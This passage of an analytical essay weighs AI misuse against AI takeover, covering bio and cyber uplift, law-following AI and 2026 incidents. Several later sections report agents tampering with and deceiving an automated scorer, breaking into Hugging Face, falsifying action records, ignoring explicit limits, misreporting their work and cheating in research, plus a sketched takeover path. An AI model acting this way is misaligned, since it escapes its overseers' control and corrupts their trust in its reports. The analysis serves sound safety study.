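They also suggest that governments and companies can greatly reduce the risk. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. If AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to where it had started. This makes destructive misuse look unusually solvable, but the experts assumed that the safeguards would work and that companies wouldn't release the weights of their most capable models, which they can't take back once people have downloaded them.

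### Help for experts

The evidence on skilled teams comes mainly from AI companies. Anthropic uses two thresholds. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons and is more relevant to existential risk.

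Anthropic's models seem to have crossed the first threshold. According to a summary of Claude Opus 4's *System card*, which describes the model's tests and risks, the company couldn't rule out in 2025 that the model gave dangerous help of this kind, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. It has treated later models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a cautious assumption about what a model might do, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which measured what a group of beginners did with one.

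Anthropic has not yet concluded that any model crosses the second threshold. But when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the system card *Claude Fable 5* that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work on difficult design problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained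 that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have counted as crossing it.

Such judgements are hard to weigh because the company both sets the threshold and decides whether its own product has crossed it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced expert teams, while the new wording requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, and the change came as its models were getting closer to the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on tests with human participants, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

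Anthropic has disclosed some of its own failures, which makes its reports more credible but also gives reason to doubt its safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the company's protections that it disclosed in August.

The following month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reported five cases, all involving researchers outside the United States. Some had got around the safeguards after the model refused their first requests. It isn't clear that any of them wanted a weapon, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's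 College London, said in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI in such cases amplifies expertise that people already have.

These cases pose a problem for companies that control access by checking who their customers are. Anthropic's Fable models block most biology research, while vetted organisations can apply for the more permissive Mythos models. This should keep out a lone extremist, but it might let in a government scientist with a real laboratory and a secret purpose, whom people worried about extinction would consider more dangerous.

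### Cyberattacks

AI's effect on cyberattacks is easier to see because the whole attack can take place on a computer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. By its account, Claude did most of the work, people stepped in only for a few important decisions, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, so the hackers couldn't rely on it completely.

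The case is good evidence that AI can do much of the work in a real attack. It is weaker evidence that AI lets amateurs do what only professionals could before, since these hackers probably had the backing of a powerful state. They also wanted information, and their success caused nothing close to a catastrophe. By September 2026, though, ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) had reported that lone individuals could create attacks that would have been impossible a year earlier.

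That month OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities and trained it to refuse harmful requests. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who keep trying would probably get through eventually, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring to catch them.

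OpenAI planned safeguards both against malicious people using Astra for attacks and against Astra itself attacking somebody without permission because it was misaligned. It had reason to take the second possibility seriously after some of its agents broke into another company's systems that summer. The same abilities would help both a criminal and an AI trying to escape human control, so a model's score on a hacking test can't show which is the greater danger.

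Cyberattacks still seem a weaker reason than pandemics to rank misuse as high as AI takeover. Criminals could shut down hospitals and power grids and kill many people, but engineers would restore most systems within weeks or months. Whether such an attack poses an existential risk depends on what else it sets off.

### Why AI companies began with biology and hacking

AI companies gave misuse a prominent place in their first safety frameworks, even though many of their safety researchers came from communities that worried more about takeover. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. OpenAI published its framework that December. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists its high-risk areas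 as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, harmful persuasion, and AI's ability to improve itself.

The companies evidently considered these dangers severe, but severity alone can't explain why they chose them. An AI-enabled coup could be at least as damaging as a cyberattack, yet OpenAI's list has no category for it. A company would find it hard to measure whether its model could help someone seize a country, and awkward to ask whether its own chief executive might use the model that way.

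Timing was probably more important. A chatbot in 2023 had no realistic chance of taking over the world, but it could conceivably have given a terrorist useful advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" level, and also during development for those that reach the "Critical" level. A system like this naturally starts with the dangers that the next few models could pose, whether or not they are the worst.

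Misuse is also easier to measure than misalignment, at least in principle. A company can run a trial like Hong and colleagues', but there is no equally simple experiment for scheming, because a scheming model would try to pass the test.

Companies haven't measured misuse very well. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. Each group in that trial had only eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. In most other tests, the model just answers questions, and the laboratory trial showed that such tests can be poor predictors of what beginners will manage to do.

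Comparing a new model with those already available can also hide a growing danger. In its recent trial, Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available, to see how much danger the release would add. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if every developer does it, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

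The companies' early attention to misuse therefore reflects timing and ease of measurement at least as much as severity, so it is poor evidence that they considered misuse the greater danger. The companies gave more space to misalignment as their models became more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses misalignment before any other threat and spends more than 60 pages on it.

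## When reducing one risk lowers or raises the other

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra had to stop criminals from using the model for attacks and stop the model from launching its own. Many other precautions also work against both misuse and misalignment, and a funder can support these without knowing which danger is greater. The ranking matters more when a measure helps against only one danger, because the money could have gone toward reducing the other, and it matters most when a measure reduces one risk but increases the other.

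Davidson told AXRP that many measures against coups also help against misalignment. The only possible conflict he mentioned was over whether to have one AI project or several. But there are similar conflicts over whom or what AI should obey and how widely companies should release it.

### Measures that help against both

*AI-enabled coups* recommends audits to check that nobody has made an AI secretly loyal to them. An auditor can test how a model behaves in unusual situations, study its internal workings and search its training data. These methods can reveal a goal that someone deliberately hid in a model, so they should also catch many models that are hiding a goal they acquired by accident in training.

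Davidson also suggests that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, safely outside the company. Auditors could then test the copy years later with better methods, and a plotter couldn't destroy the evidence by deleting the model. Filan points out that a company might hand over a different model from the one it runs. Davidson proposes checking that the two match by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the weights that change if the weights do, and Filan suggests that computer chips could make the comparison. Testing years later would help less against a misaligned AI, which might have taken over by then.

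Security teams at AI companies have concentrated on stopping people from stealing model weights. This keeps powerful models away from terrorists and hostile governments, and could also stop a misaligned model from copying itself to another computer. But an executive who wants a model's secret loyalty has to change its weights, not steal them. Davidson wants companies to put more effort into preventing unauthorised changes, which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI doing research at the company to pass its goals on to the next model.

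Companies can monitor how people and AI systems use their computing power. The same records could expose an AI that secretly runs copies of itself, which is the main worry for misalignment, and a use that looks legitimate because a senior manager ordered it, which is the main worry for coups. Someone independent of the managers would have to read the records.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging about misalignment, though OpenAI was testing its own product. It is little evidence of whether Astra would attack those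 systems if an executive told it to.

Models that follow any instruction are especially dangerous inside a company, because a plotter could give them orders and a thief could steal them. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested changing the training process so that such models never exist. Someone replied that this was plausible, and that companies could make models that were very useful internally but still had limits. If a particular test needed a model without limits, the company could remove them from a copy and delete the copy afterwards.

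Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with published rules for how it should behave. A departure from the rules could come from a training accident or from tampering, and either is worth investigating. As an example of tampering, Davidson cites xAI's Grok, whose instructions he says Elon Musk altered to promote political views Musk likes. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for meaningful rules for how AI should behave when it works for a government, and for tests of whether it follows them.

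An employee may be the first to notice that a model is hiding something or that an executive has asked for a private version. Legal protection makes it easier to report either. Davidson encourages employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. But he is nervous about employees secretly altering a model's training to prevent a coup, because a plotter would do much the same thing.

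Whistleblowers can't do much about a terrorist who has downloaded a model at home, and some other measures are even more specialised. Better masks protect against pandemics but not coups. Forethought wants legislatures and courts to use more AI so they can oversee an automated government, but this would do little to stop a pandemic or a scheming AI. Such measures compete for money, but they rarely make another risk worse.

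### Obedience helps whoever gives the orders

Alignment research can increase the risk of misuse. If it teaches AI to do exactly what its operator wants, it also makes the AI more useful to an operator who wants to seize power. Lawfare notes that American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. An AI that simply obeys has neither of these reasons to refuse. On a Lawfare podcast, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe calls such systems "AI henchmen".

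This side effect is real, but it would have to be very large to make alignment research harmful overall. Suppose again that a person uses obedient AI to take over the world in 20% of the cases where alignment succeeds. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point then lowers the chance of AI takeover by one point and raises the chance of human takeover by a fifth of a point. Human takeover would have to be more than five times as bad as AI takeover to outweigh the benefit.

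The 20% could also change, because it depends partly on which orders the AI will refuse. Developers could train AI to obey its user, to obey the law or to act on good values. The table shows how each approach would fare if developers roughly succeeded.

| Target | AI takeover | Power grabs | Destructive misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the user | Strong protection, since people can correct the AI or switch it off | Helps any plotter who controls the AI | Helps any attacker who gets access |
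| Obey the law | Good protection where the law covers what the AI does | Blocks illegal coups, but not a ruler who can change the law | Strong protection, since such attacks are already crimes |
| Act on good values | Weak protection if the values are slightly wrong and the AI resists correction | Could block even a legal power grab | Strong protection if the AI recognises the attack |

Obedience to the user does best in the first column and worst in the other two. An AI with good values could refuse to help a dictator even if his parliament had approved everything he did. But an AI that trusted its own judgement might also refuse to let people switch it off, because it thought they were making a mistake. It would be hard to tell from outside whether an AI was disobeying for good or bad reasons.

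People who fear AI takeover most have a reason to prefer obedient AI, while those who fear dictators have a reason to want AI that can refuse orders. Developers can combine obedience and refusal, for instance by training AI to obey its user except when the user asks for something illegal.

### Could AI obey the law instead?

The most developed proposal of this kind is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). It concerns AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, explains that under the proposal these agents should refuse to act illegally even when doing so would benefit the people they work for.

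O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to check that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power. Their proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. That law assumes that an employee always has a separate duty to obey the law. Otherwise, an employer could profit from a crime by getting somebody else to commit it. Replacing the employee with an AI that had no such duty would remove this restraint.

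The idea is attractive partly because the law already exists, so a company doesn't have to invent a moral code for its AI. People who disagree about morality can still agree that the AI shouldn't help with murder or treason. An AI that followed the law would also refuse most of what Davidson's plotters need it to do, such as surrounding the White House with robots.

But legislators wrote existing laws for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many of these laws depend on what someone intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. Large numbers of AI agents might also learn to get around rules meant to stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. Some actions are harmless when one person takes them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale. A misaligned AI might therefore gain a lot of power without breaking any law, so the proposal protects less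 well against AI takeover than against a coup.

The most serious objection is that the people who make or interpret the law may be on the plotter's side. A president with a loyal legislature can legalise what he wants to do. Davidson raised the case of a Supreme Court whose judges all want a coup. If AI systems accept whatever the court says, they will help with the coup.

Davidson replied that an AI could predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, and follow that. Filan thought "good faith" was hard to define. Davidson answered that the law already relies on vague ideas such as reasonable judgement, and that AI can work with them much as people do.

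The reply seems good enough for a court that suddenly cancels elections. It is less convincing when a leader takes over the courts gradually and each ruling is arguable. It also brings back the problem with good values, because the AI has to decide for itself whether judges are dishonest. An AI prepared to overrule the Supreme Court would alarm anyone who worries about AI takeover.

One compromise is for AI to do nothing when it is unsure who has legal authority, but that could let a plotter win. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% stayed out of a constitutional crisis.

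A better defence of law-following AI is that it slows a usurper down. He would have to capture the legislature or the courts before he could use the AI, and do much of this in public while opponents could still organise. Law-following AI could therefore stop a general who wanted to seize power within days, though it might not stop a leader who took over institutions gradually, as Hugo Chávez did.

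Filan also worried that AI could make the law too hard to break, since the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. The law can also be unclear, and he joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. Davidson had thought a sensible version of the proposal would leave enough room for change, but he conceded that it might not. He added that ignoring the question doesn't avoid it, because once AI runs the army, the AI's training will determine what the army does if, for example, California declares independence.

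Obeying the law still looks like the best of the three main targets for AI that works for a government, because it limits rulers without leaving much to the AI's own judgement. The idea also has growing academic support. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30 contributors.

### One project, several, or open release

The clash Davidson singled out is over how many organisations should build the most advanced AI. A single Western project would have no Western rivals to race against, so it could spend longer on safety. Attackers would also have fewer security systems to break into, and the government could give the project the best protection available. That should make it harder for terrorists and hostile states to steal advanced AI capabilities.

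Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions how large these benefits would be. China might merge its own AI projects and speed up in response. If politicians had justified the Western project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. Spies would also have more reason to attack a single project. Competition can improve safety, since companies examine their rivals' systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. On the other hand, if several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can choose the company with the weakest security.

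It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Few outsiders would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the government, which would make each less able to restrain the other. A law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or prohibit it from lobbying and investing in the media. But a powerful project might ignore such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to offer good products to survive.

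Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. Davidson told AXRP that a project carefully designed to prevent coups might be safer than the current arrangement, in which the companies face very few constraints. He would still prefer several projects under strict regulation. With two projects, for instance, one company's AI could control a military robot and the other's could shut the robot down.

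Davidson also gave AXRP rough probabilities of 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and about the same for AI takeover, while stressing that they were "very made up". A hypothetical project that cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raised the risk of a coup from 10% to 15% would be a bad idea if the two were equally harmful. It would be a good idea if a coup were only a tenth as harmful, perhaps because it affected one country and might not last. The two effects would cancel out if AI takeover were two and a half times as harmful as a coup.

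In this example, people who agree about every probability should still disagree about the project if they rank the dangers differently. But Forethought doesn't think a single project would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. If Forethought is right, the project has little benefit to offset the danger of a coup, and even someone who ranks AI takeover first should oppose it. So the disagreement may be more about how China would react than about which danger is worse.

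Releasing a model openly does the most to stop one group from keeping AI to itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* mentions it as one way the first project to build AGI could give power back to everyone else. But terrorists can download the model too, and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be misaligned. Open release also wouldn't make everyone equally powerful, because a company with a million times as much computing power as another user could run about a million times as many copies. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, accepts that decentralised development could make high safety standards harder to maintain.

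Having a few competing companies under common safety rules avoids the worst of both extremes, but each company still decides who may use its most dangerous models.

### Who may use Astra's full abilities?

OpenAI had to make that decision for Astra after rating the model's cyber abilities Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release the model widely but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber features.

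The restriction should reduce destructive misuse, since a criminal can't get the full abilities by buying a subscription. But it also keeps those abilities from many people who defend computer systems. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt innocent work unrelated to security.

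Defenders had already run into this problem. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Hugging Face's staff couldn't use the most advanced models while they were dealing with the break-in. After the first testers, OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, part of a programme for organisations that do defensive work. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, it also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, with priority for organisations such as water companies, electricity grid operators and local governments. The subsidy would make access much cheaper for defenders, but OpenAI would still choose who qualified.

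The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* objects to giving a company this power. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos, to selected partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase so that they could strengthen their defences. The post calls this a sensible precaution, but points out that one private company was deciding whose systems deserved protection and whom to trust, with no agreed public rules. People plotting a coup might also try to pressure or infiltrate a company that controlled such access, and both concerns apply to Astra as well.

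However, restricted access can also prevent power grabs. The post argues that a model with strong hacking skills reduces the number of people needed for a coup, because a small group could disable important systems at the right moment. Keeping the model from the public makes this harder for outsiders but gives an advantage to the people who control it.

The restriction on Astra probably reduces the overall danger for now. It covers only one kind of ability, OpenAI intends to widen access, and competitors are likely to develop similar models. The same policy would be much more worrying if it also covered military planning and political strategy, and if one company kept those abilities to itself for years. A public authority could set the criteria for access, but this would give more control to officials, who might want to seize power themselves.

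### How much disagreement remains

Someone who thinks AI takeover is ten times as important as misuse could still agree on many projects with someone who thinks the opposite. Both should want better audits, secure training, monitoring inside AI companies, published rules and protection for whistleblowers. They might disagree about details, such as how much of an audit budget should go to tests against a human saboteur, but the audit would help with both dangers either way.

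They would disagree more about specialised work, such as making cheaper masks or studying how scheming develops. Even here, neglectedness matters as well as the ranking, and a large funder can pay for several kinds of work at once.

Compromise is harder when the remedies conflict. A government can't both merge its AI companies and keep them independent, and at some point an AI has to obey an order or refuse it. Which risk people rank higher can determine their answers to these questions, though the answers also depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether China would speed up and how reliably developers can teach AI to follow the law. The remaining dispute is much narrower than a choice between working on misuse and working on AI takeover, but it includes some of the most important decisions governments and AI companies will make.

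## How the original reasons have fared against events

In 2026, agents broke out of tests at several companies, OpenAI shelved a model that overstepped the limits of its tasks, and AI systems did some useful alignment research. These events bear on several premises of the old ranking: that alignment is hard, that an AI would be a worse ruler than a person, that power grabs are unlikely, and that talking about power grabs divides people.

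"Alignment is hard" can mean that ordinary training gives AI systems aims their developers didn't want, or that nobody will know how to align a superintelligence by the time someone can build one. If the first claim is right, capable models should keep breaking rules in ways their developers didn't foresee, and sometimes hide it. Otherwise, serious misbehaviour should become rarer as models improve, and a fix for one failure should still work in new situations. The second claim is much harder to test, because nobody has a superintelligence to examine.

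### What happened in the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased internal model. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the ones looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could communicate.

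Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

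Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, so stealing answers was not their main aim. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they started joint projects to deceive it or tamper with it. The attack grew out of their search for information about how the scorer worked.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified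 actions, all on a small scale.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity. These limits make the exact numbers uncertain but are unlikely to change the basic story, since OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack.

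### How close was it to a takeover?

The attack is strong evidence that alignment is hard in the first sense. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, and this was much more than one system making one mistake. But as far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to gain lasting control over humanity.

People had also created much of the situation. OpenAI chose to test hacking, unknowingly set impossible tasks, and left a gap in the agents' isolation. One reader of a later post about the attack asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. Another suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information turned out to help.

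That explanation is plausible but not very reassuring. The attack supports the usual argument that AI systems could seek power as a means to some other goal, since these agents took drastic, unauthorised action just to pass a test. It gives much less support to the further step that Bales identified, from gaining useful resources to controlling people.

The attack also lends some support to Davidson's argument that misaligned AI systems from different companies might work together. More than 50 agents, not all running the same model, found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. However, all the models belonged to OpenAI and all the agents faced the same scorer, so they had an obvious common interest.

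Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of similar size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027.

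She then describes how the agents might gradually take over the company. They could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would hand over more of its work until the agents controlled both its operations and the development of future AI. If governments and armies depended on that AI by then, the agents could seize power by force.

Cotra knows the facts of the attack unusually well, but her 50% is an impression of how far AI has come, and she gives no way to measure what remains. The remaining half may be harder, because the agents she studied weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to follow a long-term plan, and a secret group of copies would need to do both for months. People would also have to keep giving the group more work without noticing. Her best reply is that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to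 fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

The attack's value as evidence about the difficulty of alignment depends on its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If a few badly designed training runs were responsible, OpenAI may be able to correct them, but if the same behaviour appears whenever developers train models hard to get results, pessimists about alignment have a much better case.

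### More capable and less obedient

Anthropic and Meta had separately reported escapes like OpenAI's from isolated test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Because several companies had the same problem, carelessness at one company is a less convincing explanation.

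AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested less. Astra sometimes continued after AISI explicitly told it that the targets were off limits. In some runs it concluded that it lacked permission for an action but took it anyway, for instance because the action seemed harmless.

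Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because AISI counted completed attacks and a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. But a model that ignores an explicit instruction is disobeying it, whether or not it thinks the situation is real.

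These results are hard to reconcile with Astra's perfect record on the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. Perhaps OpenAI had corrected the particular behaviour it knew about without making the model respect limits in general. If so, that would be a typical example of what people mean when they call alignment hard.

Astra's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some respects. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. It was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra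 launch*.

That combination suggests a conflict between two things customers want: an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and one that stops when somebody put the obstacle there to stop it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this balance remains difficult to get right.

Optimists can point out that OpenAI noticed the problem and gave up a product launch rather than release the model, as a company with a working safety process should. But this deception was visible enough for the tests to catch. The result is less reassuring about a model that could deceive its testers consistently, which is the case that worries people who fear scheming.

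### Anthropic's reasons for calling the risk low

The most important evidence on the other side is the assessment by Anthropic, the company that has made the most detailed case for optimism. In its *System card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had recently raised the rating from "very low", and explained in the *System card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, that recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain.

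According to the contents list of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal, that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm, and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models deliberately, the current models' training, and its alignment tests.

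Anthropic says its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only somewhat likely to if it is pervasive and unnoticed. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the tests having correctly ruled out pervasive misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly in larger models.

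METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether Anthropic ran its tests properly. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

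Anthropic's newer model also behaved better, at least in tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to go beyond its limits or do something hard to reverse. Anthropic had added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. If the results are accurate, they count against the idea that more capable models inevitably become less obedient. Within a week of that report, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for nearly the opposite result.

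But when Anthropic tested the same model, Opus 5.5, for misuse as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had reported a similar weakness in two earlier models in February. In some tests, they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. A model can evidently get better at respecting its user's limits and still be too willing to help a malicious user, which is the conflict between obedience and misuse in practice. Anthropic's product safeguards should block many of these requests, though.

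### Alignment research by AI

Another test of how hard alignment is would be how quickly researchers can correct misbehaviour once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, seeking power, and answering harmful requests after a jailbreak, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct them.

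For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained a small AI model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

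improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on an honesty test, for example, would have closed half of the gap. To combine several tests, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would get 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. This rewards methods that improve results on every test and makes it harder to succeed by training for just one.

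The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the researchers covered. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

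Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the best AI method was the highest scorer among roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. Most of the experiments also used very small models. But the result isn't limited to those, because the agents also reduced all ten failures together on two much larger models in a week.

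The experiment shows that some alignment problems are easier than a pessimist in 2016 might have expected. But all ten problems already had good tests, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. They contrast them with problems such as finding out what a model really knows, where a person has to judge the result and may miss a mistake. Yudkowsky's main worry belongs with those harder problems, because an AI that could deceive everybody would presumably pass the tests too.

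Some of the automated researchers also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score or by hiding that they had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected cheating. Companies that want AI to solve alignment would have to catch this kind of cheating in research that is much harder to check.

The study may matter more for deciding who should work on what. One of Karnofsky's reasons for favouring technical work on accidents was that researchers could start immediately on well-defined problems. AI can now help most easily with those problems, so one more person working on them may achieve less than in 2016. The same is true of well-defined technical work on misuse, since jailbreaks were among the ten failures. There is no comparable test for whether a law would stop a president from using AI to stay in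 power, so human researchers may be relatively more valuable there.

### Were the agents kind?

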